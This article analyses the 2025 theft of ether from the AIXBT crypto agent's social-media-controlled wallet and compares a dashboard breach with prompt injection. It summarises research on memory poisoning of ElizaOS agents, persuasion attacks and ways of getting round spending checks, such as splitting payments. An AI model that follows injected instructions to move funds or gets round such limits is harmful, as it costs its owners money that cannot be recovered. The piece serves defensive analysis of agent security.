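# The AIXBT dashboard exploit of March 2025

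## AIXBT, its wallet and the transfer of 18 March 2025

The AIXBT dashboard exploit was the theft of about 55.5 ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, then worth some $100,000. It was taken from a wallet belonging to AIXBT, an AI agent that posts commentary on crypto markets on the social network X. The transfer took place in the early hours (UTC) of 18 March 2025, after AIXBT's account published a reply ordering the payment. AIXBT's developer blamed an intruder in the dashboard, the private administrative interface for queueing the agent's replies. Many onlookers at first assumed that someone had persuaded the agent to pay.

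A pseudonymous developer known as rxbt launched AIXBT in November 2024 through Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which people create AI agents and issue tokens tied to them. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts with little human direction. AIXBT wrote short posts and replies on X under the handle @aixbt_agent, summarising what crypto accounts on the site were saying. It had nearly 300,000 followers within two months, and Poddar (2025), in *AiXBT token slides 6% after AI influencer suffers hack*, put the number at almost half a million by the time of the theft. By mid-December 2024 people had launched more than 9,000 agents and tokens on Virtuals Protocol, according to Fundstrat's investment research report *Empyreal* (2024).

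An agent token is a cryptocurrency issued alongside an agent. It trades freely, and its price depends largely on how much interest the agent attracts. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that holding the AIXBT token also gave traders access to the AIXBT Terminal, a market analysis tool. The thief took ether from a wallet rather than any of these tokens. A wallet is usually little more than a secret key, and whoever holds the key can sign transactions that move the funds at the matching address. Once the network has recorded a transfer, no bank or administrator can reverse it. About all a victim can do is ask the exchanges, where people turn crypto into ordinary money, to refuse the recipient's funds. AIXBT's team reported the thief's address to exchanges, as Poddar noted.

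### How a post became a payment

AIXBT's wallet was unusual because its owner did not have to sign anything to spend from it. AIXBT held the wallet through Simulacrum, a service run by the Empyreal project, which makes programming tools for crypto developers. Empyreal's *Ecosystem*, a page listing the project's products, describes Simulacrum as a way to trade or tip "through simple social media posts". The service opened around the end of November 2024, and within two weeks users had created more than 7,000 tokens with it.

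Simulacrum's *Overview* explains that observers can easily agree on what a public profile said at a given time. If they agree, the post can stand in for a signature. The user posts the transaction on X, and the service translates it into a command and executes it. A wallet therefore belongs to a social media account. Simulacrum's *Wallet Info* states that the service recognises the owner by X user ID, and that one owner can have several wallets, with number 0 as the default.

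Simulacrum's *Existential Attestation* lists what happens between the post and the payment:

1. An indexer, a program that looks for valid commands, detects the post and lists it as a pending transaction.
2. The indexer asks a group of validators to verify that the post exists.
3. The command goes into a queue for the next block of a "synthetic blockchain", a ledger that Simulacrum keeps on top of an ordinary one.
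4. Once a block includes the command, Simulacrum executes it.

The ordinary blockchain underneath was Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, and that is where the ether itself moved.

The validators in the second step attest only to basic facts about a post. Simulacrum's *Validators* gives the example of confirming that a user posted "hello world" at 1:25 in the afternoon and that the post has ten likes. At first, two of three validators had to agree. This guards against a faulty or dishonest validator reporting a post that nobody made, but not against an unauthorized person causing the account to publish a real one, because the validators confirm only that the post exists.

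Commands have a fixed structure. The fields listed in Simulacrum's *Commands* include the amount, the owner, the wallet, the time and a number for cancelling the command. No field limits the amount or requires a second approval. The published structure is partly a working draft, and one field has the comment "maybe we don't need this", so the running service may have differed in places. Another field holds modifiers, which tell the service what sort of action the user wants. In Simulacrum's *Modifiers* these look like hashtags. For example, #token followed by #launch marks a command that launches a token. The reply that cost AIXBT its ether carried the tags #simu and #tip. On the same pattern, #simu would address the service and #tip would name the action, although the documentation's examples use other tags.

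In December 2024, Simulacrum's ability to understand natural language was still mostly a plan, though press reports tended to describe the platform as already having it. Fundstrat wrote that Empyreal intended to add language models later so that users would no longer need set commands, and Simulacrum's *FAQ* describes a limited set of actions, in a consistent format, that AI agents can use to give instructions. If the service still worked this way in March, a correctly formed post from AIXBT's account was enough to send a stranger 55.5 ETH, and Simulacrum did not check whether the transfer made sense.

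Three months earlier, Fundstrat had noted the risk that using social media profiles as wallets could be less secure than using conventional ones, since anyone who got into a profile could reach its funds. Its report was otherwise enthusiastic about Empyreal and predicted that the project's token, EMP, would rise much further. According to rxbt's account of the theft, the intruder did not need the login to AIXBT's profile on X, because the dashboard could make the profile post, which for Simulacrum's purposes was equivalent to having the login.

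### The CHAOS token and the money in the wallet

AIXBT was among Simulacrum's first users. Empyreal ran its own agent, Simmi, to demonstrate the service, and the two agents posted back and forth on X so often that people began to call them friends. Simmi once tipped AIXBT $1,000 through Simulacrum, using the same operation that later sent AIXBT's ether to a stranger.

In early December 2024 a user called Mongsieur suggested on X that AIXBT mark the friendship with a token. According to AMBCrypto's *AIXBT's Chaos token sets new milestone in AI-driven crypto innovations*, AIXBT launched one through Simulacrum under the ticker CHAOS and described it as a "shared vision of agent sovereignty". This needed no technical work, since Simulacrum let users create and manage tokens entirely from X. CHAOS reached a market value of $25 million within 24 hours and later passed $35 million, but by 13 December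 it had dropped to around $6 million. AIXBT had therefore already taken a financial action in public at a user's suggestion, which may be one reason so many of its followers assumed in March that it had done so again.

AIXBT earned money from CHAOS through trading fees. Traders paid a 1% fee when they bought or sold the token on Uniswap, an automated exchange. Half of the fee went to AIXBT as the token's creator, a quarter to Empyreal and a quarter to holders of EMP. Reports differ on how much AIXBT received. AMBCrypto, relying on a trader known as Crypto Kaduna, reported that AIXBT had earned over $200,000. Yellow's *AIXBT's CHAOS Token Hits $25M Market Cap Within 24 Hours Of Launch* (2024) gives the same figure as the total of all fees, which would make AIXBT's half about $100,000. Fundstrat later put the combined fees from CHAOS and Simmi's own token at over $600,000, half of it for Empyreal.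 That left something over $300,000 for the two agents, which is consistent with either figure for AIXBT.

These fees may well have been the source of the ether stolen in March, but that is an inference. Fundstrat wrote that both agents were accumulating fees they could freely spend on further transactions, and it directed readers to Simulacrum's explorer to follow their wallets. Zerion's price-tracking page for the token, *CHAOS (CHAOS)*, lists AIXBT's Simulacrum account page as the token's website. The sums also roughly match. But more than three months passed between the launch and the theft. In that time the price of ether changed, and AIXBT could have spent some of its money or received more from elsewhere, as it had from Simmi. Only the wallet's transaction history could show where the 55.5 ETH came from.

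### The transfer

According to rxbt, the intruder used the dashboard to queue two replies for AIXBT's account to publish. At 1:58 UTC on 18 March (Poddar gives the time as about 2:00), the account published a reply tagged #simu and #tip, which ordered a tip for a user called Fungus Man, whose handle was 0xhungusman. Simulacrum executed the order on Base, and its own X account announced, "Your tip of 55.50 ETH is a go!" A link led to the transaction on Basescan, a website that displays Base's public records. Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* reproduces the post.

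This announcement is good evidence for the amount, better than anything AIXBT posted afterwards. Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* records that the agent at one stage wrongly gave its loss as 30 ETH. Poddar wrote that two transactions together drained 55 ETH, which would match the two queued replies, but the single tip of 55.50 ETH already accounts for the whole loss. Perhaps one of the replies failed as a command, or had some other purpose, such as making the exchange look natural.

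Posts from the exchange soon disappeared from X, as did the recipient's account. Poddar reported that the hacker had deleted the account, but a Cryptonews report archived in the AI Incident Database stated that X had suspended it. According to one source, a stranger then took over the handle. If so, anything that appeared under the name 0xhungusman after the theft is not reliable evidence of who the thief was.

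AIXBT posted that its "simu wallet was cooked but core systems unaffected", which caused some early confusion about which wallet had lost the money. The evidence favours reading "simu" as short for Simulacrum. The reply carried the tag #simu, Simulacrum's account announced the payment, and both Poddar and the news site Decrypt identified the wallet as the one AIXBT held through Simulacrum. The Block instead explained the phrase as a reference to a "simulation wallet" used to build model portfolios. *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), repeats that explanation, which could mislead readers into thinking that the funds were part of a simulation or that the thief had broken into a testing system.

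### The size of the loss and the fall in the token

Reports agree on what the thief took but value it at between about $100,000 and $106,200. The lower figure is a round number. Poddar's figure of $104,000 for 55.50 ETH implies a price of about $1,874 per ether, and $106,200 implies about $1,914. The outlets may have converted the sum at different hours, which would easily explain a 2% gap.

The reported fall in the price of the AIXBT token varies more, from 6% to 21%, though the outlets nearly agree on the price it fell to. The Block reported on the afternoon of 18 March, New York time, that the token was down over 21% on the day, at around $0.094. The Cryptonews report in the AI Incident Database gave a drop of 15.5%, to $0.09, followed by a recovery of less than one percent. Poddar, whose article is dated the next day, gave a drop of 6.2%, to $0.09628. These figures imply starting prices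 of roughly $0.119, $0.107 and $0.103, so the outlets were evidently measuring from different moments. None of the three isolates the effect of the theft, and the larger percentages may include a decline that began before it.

The token had already been falling since January, as had agent tokens generally. Poddar put its total value at $755 million at its peak in mid-January and $82.5 million after the theft, a fall of 89% in two months. Even a drop of 21% is modest by comparison. But on the smallest of the three estimates, the token's holders still lost about $5.5 million on paper in a day, about fifty times what Fungus Man received, although none of the stolen ether had belonged to them.

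## Was the dashboard breached or the agent tricked?

Everyone agrees that AIXBT's account published the order that moved the ether, but not on who wrote it. It could have been an intruder using the dashboard, the language model after someone had prompted it to send the ether, or a member of AIXBT's team.

### The developer's account

rxbt posted at least two statements on X after the theft. The first blamed "unauthorized access to a part of our infra" and, as Protos reported, denied that anyone had tricked the agent. The second, which Digital Money Box reproduces in part, had the title "Investigation report" but was only a few sentences long. It attributed the loss to two malicious replies that a hacker had queued in the dashboard.

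If this is right, the language model had no part in the decision to send the 55.5 ETH and could not have blocked it. The intruder wrote the reply in the dashboard, AIXBT's account published it, and Simulacrum sent the money because the post came from the right account.

This weakens one of rxbt's arguments. According to The Shib Daily's *Hacker Steals 55 ETH by Exploiting AI Crypto Bot Dashboard* (2025), rxbt ruled out manipulation partly because the team had added "strong safeguards over the last months". But if those safeguards only limited what the model would write, an intruder who bypassed the model also bypassed them, and the theft is not evidence of whether they worked. rxbt did not describe the safeguards, so outsiders cannot judge how much harder they made it to trick the agent.

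rxbt also wrote that "the AI and X account are fine" and that the loss did not affect core systems. This may be true in a narrow sense. The intruder need not have changed the model or stolen the login to X. But someone had still published a post as AIXBT and spent its money, and rxbt did not say which systems counted as core. As for the money, rxbt told a user on X that the team had not intended it for its operations.

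Much of the confusion in the press comes from the word "replies". rxbt's mention of queued replies most naturally refers to posts that AIXBT's account was going to publish. The Block seems to have taken them for messages other people sent to AIXBT, since it reported that the replies had prompted the agent to pay. The Cryptonews article that Digital Money Box republished changed "replies" to "fraudulent prompts" instructing the agent to transfer funds. Poddar wrote that the hacker "manipulated the AI into approving two transactions", and then reported rxbt's statement that the AI was not compromised.

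The difference matters because a model acts on the prompts it receives. A dashboard could let an operator give the model an instruction and then publish whatever the model writes. If the intruder queued prompts in a dashboard like that, the model took part in the theft, and the intruder manipulated the agent as well as breaching the dashboard. rxbt's denial contradicts this, but rxbt never explained how the dashboard worked.

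### The case that someone tricked the agent

Many onlookers first thought the agent had been tricked, and that AIXBT's model had read a message from Fungus Man and written the payment order itself. According to BlockTempo, a Chinese-language crypto news site, people on X called the transfer phishing, which means tricking people into handing over money or passwords. AIXBT seemed to confirm this when it posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon". It called the loss a hard-learned lesson about automating high-value transactions.

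It was plausible that the agent had been tricked. A language model receives its instructions and the posts it has to answer as one stream of text, so it can mistake an outsider's post for an instruction. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. AIXBT routinely answered strangers in public, and a post in the right format was enough to spend its money. BlockTempo quotes S4mmy, a pseudonymous researcher of decentralised AI, who compared the theft to that of Freysa, an agent that offered a reward to anyone who could persuade it to release its funds. S4mmy thought much the same thing had happened to AIXBT, except that AIXBT had not invited anyone to try.

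The launch of the CHAOS token after a user's suggestion is the obvious precedent for the tricked-agent explanation, but it supports that explanation only if the model wrote the launch command by itself. None of the reports establishes that it did. If the dashboard already existed in December 2024, a team member could have used it to publish the command.

The Block combined the two explanations. It wrote that the attacker appeared to have coaxed AIXBT through a series of posts and also to have gained control over part of its operations, "possibly by injecting faulty commands or data". It then defined command injection as an attack that runs arbitrary commands on a host operating system. Unlike prompt injection, command injection targets the server and can succeed without a language model. An intruder could have reached the dashboard this way, which would support rxbt's account. *Giving AI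 Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) also calls the theft a command injection attack, but its only source is a post on Binance Square, a crypto exchange's social platform.

PointGuard AI, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, makes the firmest claim that the agent was tricked. Its *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss* says that attackers conditioned the agent with repeated external inputs and compromised no infrastructure. It offers no evidence for this and does not mention rxbt's denial. It also dates the attack to 19 March, a day late, and says the agent signed blockchain transactions, although the owner of a Simulacrum wallet does not sign anything. The page shows only that this version of events was still circulating after rxbt's statements.

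### Scam, insider or human operator

Nobody has published evidence of an inside job. The suspicion comes from The Block's remark that the loss appeared to be "either a scam or an exploit". The Block did not say who might have run the scam, and may only have meant that Fungus Man had conned the agent.

Any insider with a dashboard login could have queued the same two replies, and the recipient was an anonymous account that soon vanished. A motive for the team as a whole is harder to find, since it presumably controlled the wallet already and could have spent the ether without staging a theft. The AIXBT token also fell, and if the team held even 2% of the tokens, it would have lost about as much on paper as the thief gained. An employee or contractor with a login and few tokens would have had a better motive, and rxbt's phrase "unauthorized access" would fit that case too.

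Protos raised a different doubt, about whether AIXBT was an AI agent at all. It put "AI" in quotation marks and called AIXBT a "so-called agent". In response to AIXBT's remark about automating large transactions, it wrote that the account could hardly remove automations and remain an AI agent. That objection is weak, since a model can keep writing posts by itself while a person approves every payment. But rxbt's explanation gives the doubt some support, because it implies that people with access to the dashboard could post as AIXBT. The statements do not show how often they did.

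An intruder could have used the dashboard in the way rxbt described even if a person had been writing most of AIXBT's posts. Human control would mainly weaken the explanation that the agent was tricked. If Fungus Man had talked a person into paying, the theft would have been ordinary fraud, with no lesson about language models.

### Weighing the evidence

AIXBT's posts are poor evidence for any of these explanations. The agent mainly summarised what crypto accounts on X were saying, and after the transfer many of them said that someone had tricked it. "Got baited" may simply have repeated this claim. There is no indication that the model could look up how the reply had reached its account. It also got other facts wrong, including the size of the loss. BlockTempo reports that AIXBT put its token's peak value at $313 million, less than half of Poddar's figure, though it may have been referring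 to a more recent peak.

AIXBT's account of the loss changed after rxbt's statement. In what The Shib Daily called an automated reply to rxbt, AIXBT wrote that its core systems were unaffected. Later, when people on X jokingly asked it for tips of their own, it replied that the loss was a security incident, that it would not send assets casually and that it was tracking the hacker's address. These replies are no better evidence than the earlier post, since by then AIXBT could have been repeating its developer.

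The refusals may be weak evidence that the agent wasn't tricked. If a message on X had been enough to extract 55.5 ETH, other people had good reason to try the same thing, and none of the reports mentions a second payment. But the thief may have emptied the wallet, or the team may have disconnected it.

The dashboard explanation rests on rxbt's word. Cryptonews wrote that "further analysis" had traced the breach to administrative controls, but it did not name an analyst or describe any analysis, and the details it gave match rxbt's post. The other outlets that reported a breach also relied on rxbt, so the number of articles repeating the explanation does not make it more likely. rxbt also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because a team can repair a dashboard fairly quickly, while an agent that strangers can persuade to give away its money has a flaw in the product itself.

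Even so, rxbt's explanation is probably right. It is specific, and in giving it the team admitted to a security failure of its own. The main weakness of the tricked-agent explanation is that nobody has produced a message that persuaded AIXBT to pay. If Fungus Man had sent one in public, one of AIXBT's many followers would probably have kept a copy. One user, supremeleadoor, did share a screenshot that identified Fungus Man as the recipient, but none of the press reports quotes such a message. This is an argument from silence, and it is weaker because the exchange was deleted, so the tricked-agent explanation remains possible.

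Four records could settle the question, or at least narrow it:

| Record | If an intruder used the dashboard | If someone tricked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard access logs | An unfamiliar login, or unusual use of a familiar one, before 1:58 UTC | No unusual activity |
| Reply queue | Text that a dashboard user entered | Text that the model generated |
| Simulacrum's logs | A valid command from AIXBT's account | A valid command from AIXBT's account |
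| Deleted thread on X | Perhaps only an ordinary post for AIXBT to answer | A message that led the agent to pay |

The reply queue would be the most direct evidence, particularly if the team also recorded the model's inputs and outputs. The access logs might reveal an insider, although a thief with a stolen staff password would leave much the same trace. Simulacrum's logs could show whether the second queued reply was a command that failed, but not who wrote the post. They also have the advantage of being outside the AIXBT team's control.

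On the day of the theft, The Block noted that there was no detailed technical breakdown yet. Searches in English and Chinese turn up no later post-mortem and no report that the ether was recovered or the thief identified.

### How the incident databases recorded the theft

Two public collections of AI incidents list the theft, and both draw on press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* relies only on the Cryptonews article, so it repeats the phrase "fraudulent prompts". A reader could easily conclude from this that the intruder had given the model instructions.

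The entry is otherwise cautious. Its title refers to "alleged" prompts and a "purported" AI trading agent, and its description hedges nearly every claim. A French page for the same incident omits the hedges and presents the breach as fact. An automated classifier filed the case under security vulnerabilities and attacks, with a human cause and an intentional outcome, but those labels would fit either a dashboard breach or a deliberate trick. The entry also lists 0xhungusman, the thief's handle, as the party that deployed the AI system, which is true only in a very loose sense.

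The OECD monitor collects news automatically, and software wrote its summary of the case. The summary acknowledges unauthorised access to the dashboard but attributes the transfer to "malicious prompts", so it has the same ambiguity as the press coverage. The monitor classifies the event as an AI incident on the grounds that misuse of an AI system led directly to financial harm. Its explanation refers to "a malfunction or misuse", which leaves open whether the agent itself did anything wrong. The page carries a warning that its contents are not the OECD's official views. Neither entry independently confirms what rxbt said.

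### The four announced measures

rxbt announced four measures: the team had migrated its servers, swapped keys, paused access to the dashboard and reported the hacker's addresses to exchanges. Only the team's word supports the first three as well. How much they would help depends on which explanation is correct.

Moving to clean servers makes sense after a breach, because an intruder may leave hidden software on the old ones to get back in later. The move would not help if the team copied a flawed dashboard to the new servers, or if the intruder had logged in with a stolen password. It also would not stop someone from tricking the agent with posts, because the same model would still read the same kinds of posts. An insider would lose access only if the team withheld it on the new servers.

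Replacing the keys would shut out an intruder who had copied the old ones, but it would not stop an insider who received the new ones or keep a tricked model from ordering a payment. rxbt did not specify which keys the team had replaced. They could have been the credentials for the servers, for the dashboard or for posting to X, and replacing each would close a different route of attack.

Pausing the dashboard closed the route that rxbt described while the pause lasted. It would also have closed that route to an insider, unless that person could reach the servers directly, but it would not have protected an agent that strangers could persuade in public. rxbt said the pause was for security upgrades but did not specify them. A second login step, for example, would address a stolen password, while requiring two people to approve each queued reply would also hinder an insider.

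Reporting the addresses to exchanges was an attempt to recover the money or find the thief. It didn't close any route into the system, and it would have been equally useful whichever explanation is correct. It could work only if the thief took the ether to an exchange that cooperated. BlockTempo reports that the tip went to an address beginning 0x1C3. rxbt wrote of "addresses" in the plural, which may mean that the thief had already moved some of the ether to another address.

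rxbt never disclosed how the intruder got into the dashboard, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team fixed the original weakness. None of the four measures changed the arrangement by which a single post could empty the wallet. The team could have disconnected the wallet from AIXBT's account, limited the size of payments or required a person to approve large ones. Any of these would have offered some protection whether the next order came from an intruder or from the model, but rxbt's announcement did not mention them.

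## What the theft taught about agents that hold money

The lessons people drew from the theft depended on how they thought it had happened. Cryptonews accepted rxbt's account and wrote about the dashboard, while the researcher S4mmy thought Fungus Man had talked the agent into paying and so wrote about the agent. Others questioned whether an agent should hold money at all.

### Securing the dashboard

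In the article republished by Digital Money Box, Cryptonews called "human-controlled administrative interfaces" a critical and overlooked vulnerability and said that agents are only as secure as the frameworks and protocols around them. This is hard to dispute if an intruder did queue the replies, since a better-protected dashboard could have prevented the theft without any change to the model.

Once AIXBT had a Simulacrum wallet, anyone who could publish through the dashboard could also use it to send money, so it needed to be protected like a payment system. A team could easily overlook this risk because a tool for queueing posts on X does not look like something that can spend $100,000. The team could also have made the dashboard reject any manually queued reply that contained Simulacrum's tags. This would have stopped someone with a stolen login, though probably not someone who controlled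 the server and could remove the filter.

The same article, in the copy archived by the AI Incident Database, reported a broader proposal by Ingo Rübe, founder of the digital identity project KILT. Rübe wants agents to have verifiable identities and developers to deposit collateral when they launch one, so that people harmed by an agent can seek compensation. Neither idea fits this case well. Everybody knew which agent had published the order, so the only unidentified party was Fungus Man. The ether had belonged to AIXBT's own side, so any compensation would have gone to the people who had put up the collateral.

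### Testing the agent

S4mmy argued that developers should test agents harder before letting them manage funds. On rxbt's account, even a model that had resisted every trick in a thousand trials would have lost the same 55.5 ETH, so a useful test would have had to include the dashboard, for example by hiring someone to try to break into it.

The advice makes more sense if someone tricked the agent, and research from the same month shows that this was a practical risk. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied ElizaOS, a popular framework for building crypto agents, and showed with a small amount of real ether that outsiders could redirect an agent's transfers to themselves. Instructing the model to distrust outside text stopped the simplest attack, but not attacks that planted false entries in the agent's stored history. Further training of the model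 worked better.

Patlan and colleagues also considered an intruder who breaks into the system behind an agent and edits the agent's stored history directly. The false entries would trick the agent and could remain after the team had closed the intruder's way in. Nothing suggests that this happened to AIXBT, but the possibility is a reason to check an agent's memory after any breach, even one that seems to have affected only a dashboard.

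More recent evidence comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which used a system called ROGUE-AI to rebuild 96 reported agent failures as 108 controlled experiments. Each runs offline on invented data, and 106 have at least two versions. One version contains the hazard blamed in the original report, such as a test suite that shares a database with the live site. Another, the matched control, is meant to be identical except that it lacks the hazard. A model attempts the same task in both, and ordinary code then inspects the files, ledgers and sent messages to decide whether harm occurred.

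The hazard's effect is the harm rate with it minus the harm rate without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident runs and 1 of 549 control runs, a difference of 17.7 percentage points. Across five current models, the harm rate was 18% to 33% in incident runs and at most 1% in controls.

These results support S4mmy's call for more testing, but they suggest that testing for persuasion would miss most failures. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, Wang and colleagues attributed only one to persuasion in conversation, the kind of attack that Freysa invited. They attributed 82 to untrusted instructions, such as text on a web page that the agent followed, but researchers had staged most of those. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker. In those, the agent did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard.

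If rxbt is right, AIXBT's loss falls outside ROGUE-AI. The project excludes incidents caused by a vendor's own infrastructure, and it requires that the harm came from an action the agent chose. It replicates an incident by having a model make the original decision again, and according to rxbt the model made no decision. If someone tricked the agent with a message, the theft could qualify, but a faithful replication would need that message, which nobody has produced.

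### Stolen access, agent error and injected instructions

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly gave a large holding of memecoins, tokens that people trade mostly as a joke, to a user on X who had posted a sad story. The agent made the payment itself, so nobody needed to steal access to its wallet. In a headline cited by Marino and Juels, CoinDesk called it a "tipping blunder" and valued the tokens at $450,000. The ROGUE-AI catalogue includes a $441,000 wallet transfer that is probably the same event. Wang and colleagues group that transfer with failures that had no attacker, and one of the hazards they list for that group is a token amount in the wrong unit.

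The other loss began with an instruction injected by an outsider. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, relayed it, and a transfer of funds followed. According to rxbt, AIXBT's loss came from stolen access, although many people first thought that it had also begun with an injected instruction.

Better models help with error and injection. Wang and colleagues reproduced the $441,000 transfer and the one that Grok relayed only with Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, and not with any of the five current models. But a better model doesn't protect against a stolen login. Limits on the wallet itself could reduce the damage from error, injection and stolen logins, because they apply to a payment regardless of why it was made.

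### Limits outside the agent

Protos reported AIXBT's remark that the loss was a lesson about automating high-value transactions. The remark is sound whoever wrote the order, because Simulacrum processed a tip of 55.5 ETH the same way as a tip of a few dollars.

If Simulacrum had blocked any transfer of more than 1 ETH from AIXBT's wallet, the intruder's two queued replies could have moved at most 2 ETH, even if both had been valid payment orders. That is about 3.6% of the 55.5 ETH stolen, and was worth about $3,750 at the price implied by Poddar's figures.

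The cap would have worked only if the dashboard could not change it. Otherwise, an intruder could have raised it to 100 ETH before queueing the replies and taken everything. The cap also could not have been a field in the payment command, because whoever wrote the post would have chosen its value. Simulacrum would have had to store the cap separately and accept changes only through a route that did not depend on AIXBT's X account.

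A cap on each transfer also does little against an intruder with enough time, who could still have emptied the wallet with 56 replies. A daily limit deals with this, because at 2 ETH a day the theft would have taken 28 days, and the team or one of AIXBT's followers would presumably have noticed.

Without any help from Simulacrum, the team could have kept a working balance of perhaps 1 ETH in the Simulacrum wallet and moved the rest to a wallet whose key had no connection to the dashboard or the agent. An intruder could then have taken only that balance plus whatever arrived before someone moved it. The new arrivals could have mattered if the trading fees from CHAOS went straight into the Simulacrum wallet.

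Alternatively, each payment could have required approval from a second person using a separate login or device. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that release money only when a human, or a more trusted agent, adds a signature. The second person could have stopped both replies by checking them and refusing.

The table compares these arrangements when an intruder controls the dashboard but cannot change the limits, refill the wallet or act as the second approver.

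| Arrangement | Most the intruder could take in a day with two replies | Most the intruder could take in a day with unlimited replies |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, as in March 2025 | 55.5 ETH | 55.5 ETH |
| Cap of 1 ETH per transfer | 2 ETH | 55.5 ETH |
| Cap of 1 ETH per transfer and 2 ETH per day | 2 ETH | 2 ETH |
| Working balance of 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 1 ETH |
| Second person refuses the payments | 0 | 0 |

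The caps would have reduced AIXBT's autonomy only slightly. A tip like the $1,000 it once received from Simmi was worth about half an ether at March 2025 prices, so AIXBT could still have sent a tip that size on its own. A small working balance is more restrictive, because the agent cannot save up for anything large and depends on people to refill the wallet. But rxbt said the team had not intended the money for AIXBT's operations, so moving most of it elsewhere would hardly have affected what the agent did from day to day.

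Requiring approval restricts the agent the most, since it can then propose payments but not make them, and it is also slow. Base's *x402 payments*, a guide to a tool that lets AI assistants pay websites for individual requests, says the tool currently suits larger purchases better because the user must approve and sign every payment. A team could require approval only above a certain amount, so that the agent could send small tips freely but would have needed approval for the 55.5 ETH tip.

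In ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues tested a defence in which a simulated user had to approve the agent's actions, and the five models caused no harm in 135 runs. However, GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in only 7 of 27 runs with this defence, against 94 of 234 runs without it. The comparison is rough, because the larger group must cover many more tasks. The simulated user was also unusually dependable and approved only what the task called for. A person who has approved fifty harmless tips may not read the next one carefully, and Marino and Juels warn that agents could deceive people into giving rubber-stamp approval.

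The evidence on spending caps is less direct, because Wang and colleagues grouped them with other checks on an agent's tools, such as lists of permitted recipients. Across the five models, harm occurred in 26 of 730 runs with these checks, or under 4%. When the researchers adapted the scenario to get around the check, harm occurred in 98 of 352 runs, or 28%. Many of the adapted versions changed only the form of the action, much as an intruder might split one large payment into 56 small ones.

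Tracking the source of the data behind an action also prevented all harm in the basic tests and let most tasks finish. It might have caught an order that originated in a stranger's post, but probably not one that came from the dashboard, which the system had good reason to trust.

The most drastic limit is to let an agent receive money but not send it. Patlan and colleagues considered this for ElizaOS and noted that it may be impractical for people who want an agent to automate their trading. AIXBT mainly wrote commentary, so the limit would have been a much smaller sacrifice there.

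### Should agents keep their own assets?

Odaily, a Chinese-language crypto news outlet, concluded that the theft was a severe blow to the idea of agents keeping their own assets. That conclusion is reasonable if someone persuaded AIXBT to send the money, but if an intruder used the dashboard, the theft is weak evidence about whether a model can look after money, because AIXBT never had sole control of its funds. Its team could also spend them by posting as AIXBT. A person who kept ether in a Simulacrum wallet and scheduled posts through the same dashboard could have lost the ether in the same way.

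In a position paper first posted in July 2025 and since revised, Marino and Juels argue more generally that access to crypto makes the harm an agent does harder to stop, reverse or trace. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, and it has to know who its customers are, but no central institution has those powers over a blockchain, and addresses do not carry names.

In their main example, an agent told to increase its holdings launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a blockchain program that even its creator usually cannot alter. The contract could keep attracting victims after the agent had shut down. Smart contracts also pay automatically once someone meets their conditions, so an agent could use one to hire accomplices who had no reason to trust it.

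Parts of this match the AIXBT case, but here a human thief benefited from the irreversible payment and the anonymous address. According to rxbt, the thief used the agent to steal, and the agent did not choose to do harm. The theft also did not involve smart contracts that recruit accomplices.

Marino and Juels anticipate the objection that these are familiar blockchain harms, now carried out by AI agents. They answer that agents operate at scale, make errors and may develop intermediate goals of their own, and that this combination is new. The combination may be new, but if rxbt is right, AIXBT is a poor example of it, because the theft needed none of those properties.

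They also acknowledge that crypto payments can sometimes be controlled. Exchanges can refuse suspicious funds, which is why rxbt reported the addresses. The issuers of some stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value against an ordinary currency, can freeze them. If AIXBT's wallet had held one of these instead of ether, its team could have asked the issuer to freeze the stolen coins, although a quick thief would have exchanged them first.

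Marino and Juels call the theft command injection and cite a Binance Square post whose title does not use that term. In the title, Anh Ba Cong attributes the loss to "two messages", probably the two replies in rxbt's statement, and asks what vulnerability lay behind it. If Marino and Juels mean that someone fed the agent a command, they contradict rxbt. If they mean an attack on the server, they are describing a way into the dashboard that rxbt never mentioned. Their wider argument does not depend on the label, but the label is not good evidence of how the theft happened.

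### Coinbase for Agents

Firms continued to give agents access to money after the March 2025 theft. Ang (2026) reports in *Who's trading your crypto?* that more than 150,000 customers of the brokerage Robinhood had opened accounts for agents by late September 2026. The crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit had introduced similar features. Many of these products let an agent trade with its user's money, which is a more modest arrangement than giving the agent assets of its own.

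In June 2026, the crypto exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which connects assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to a customer's account, where they can trade and pay for data. In its announcement, Coinbase compared this to giving the agent a gift card rather than a bank account. At launch, customers could confine an agent to a separate portfolio, which works like the small balance described above. Coinbase said rules on spending and trade size would follow "soon".

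Coinbase customers can now set a maximum for each order and another for any 24-hour period. Coinbase enforces both on its own servers, where neither a prompt nor the agent can change them. The limits are optional, and without them orders have no cap. They also do not cover some actions, such as closing an existing position. Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio and fund it only with what they are willing to risk.

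The strictest limit is on where money can go. The agent's tools can withdraw money from the customer's Coinbase account only to pay approved data providers, up to 5 USDC at a time (USDC is a stablecoin worth about a dollar). An agent with these tools could not have sent a stranger 55.5 ETH, even if someone had tricked it, though it could still lose money through bad trades.

Whether a person must approve an order depends on how the customer connects. With the official Coinbase plugin for ChatGPT, the customer approves each order on a confirmation card. A custom connection from ChatGPT to the same service doesn't add this card, according to Coinbase's setup guide, although ChatGPT's own permissions still apply.

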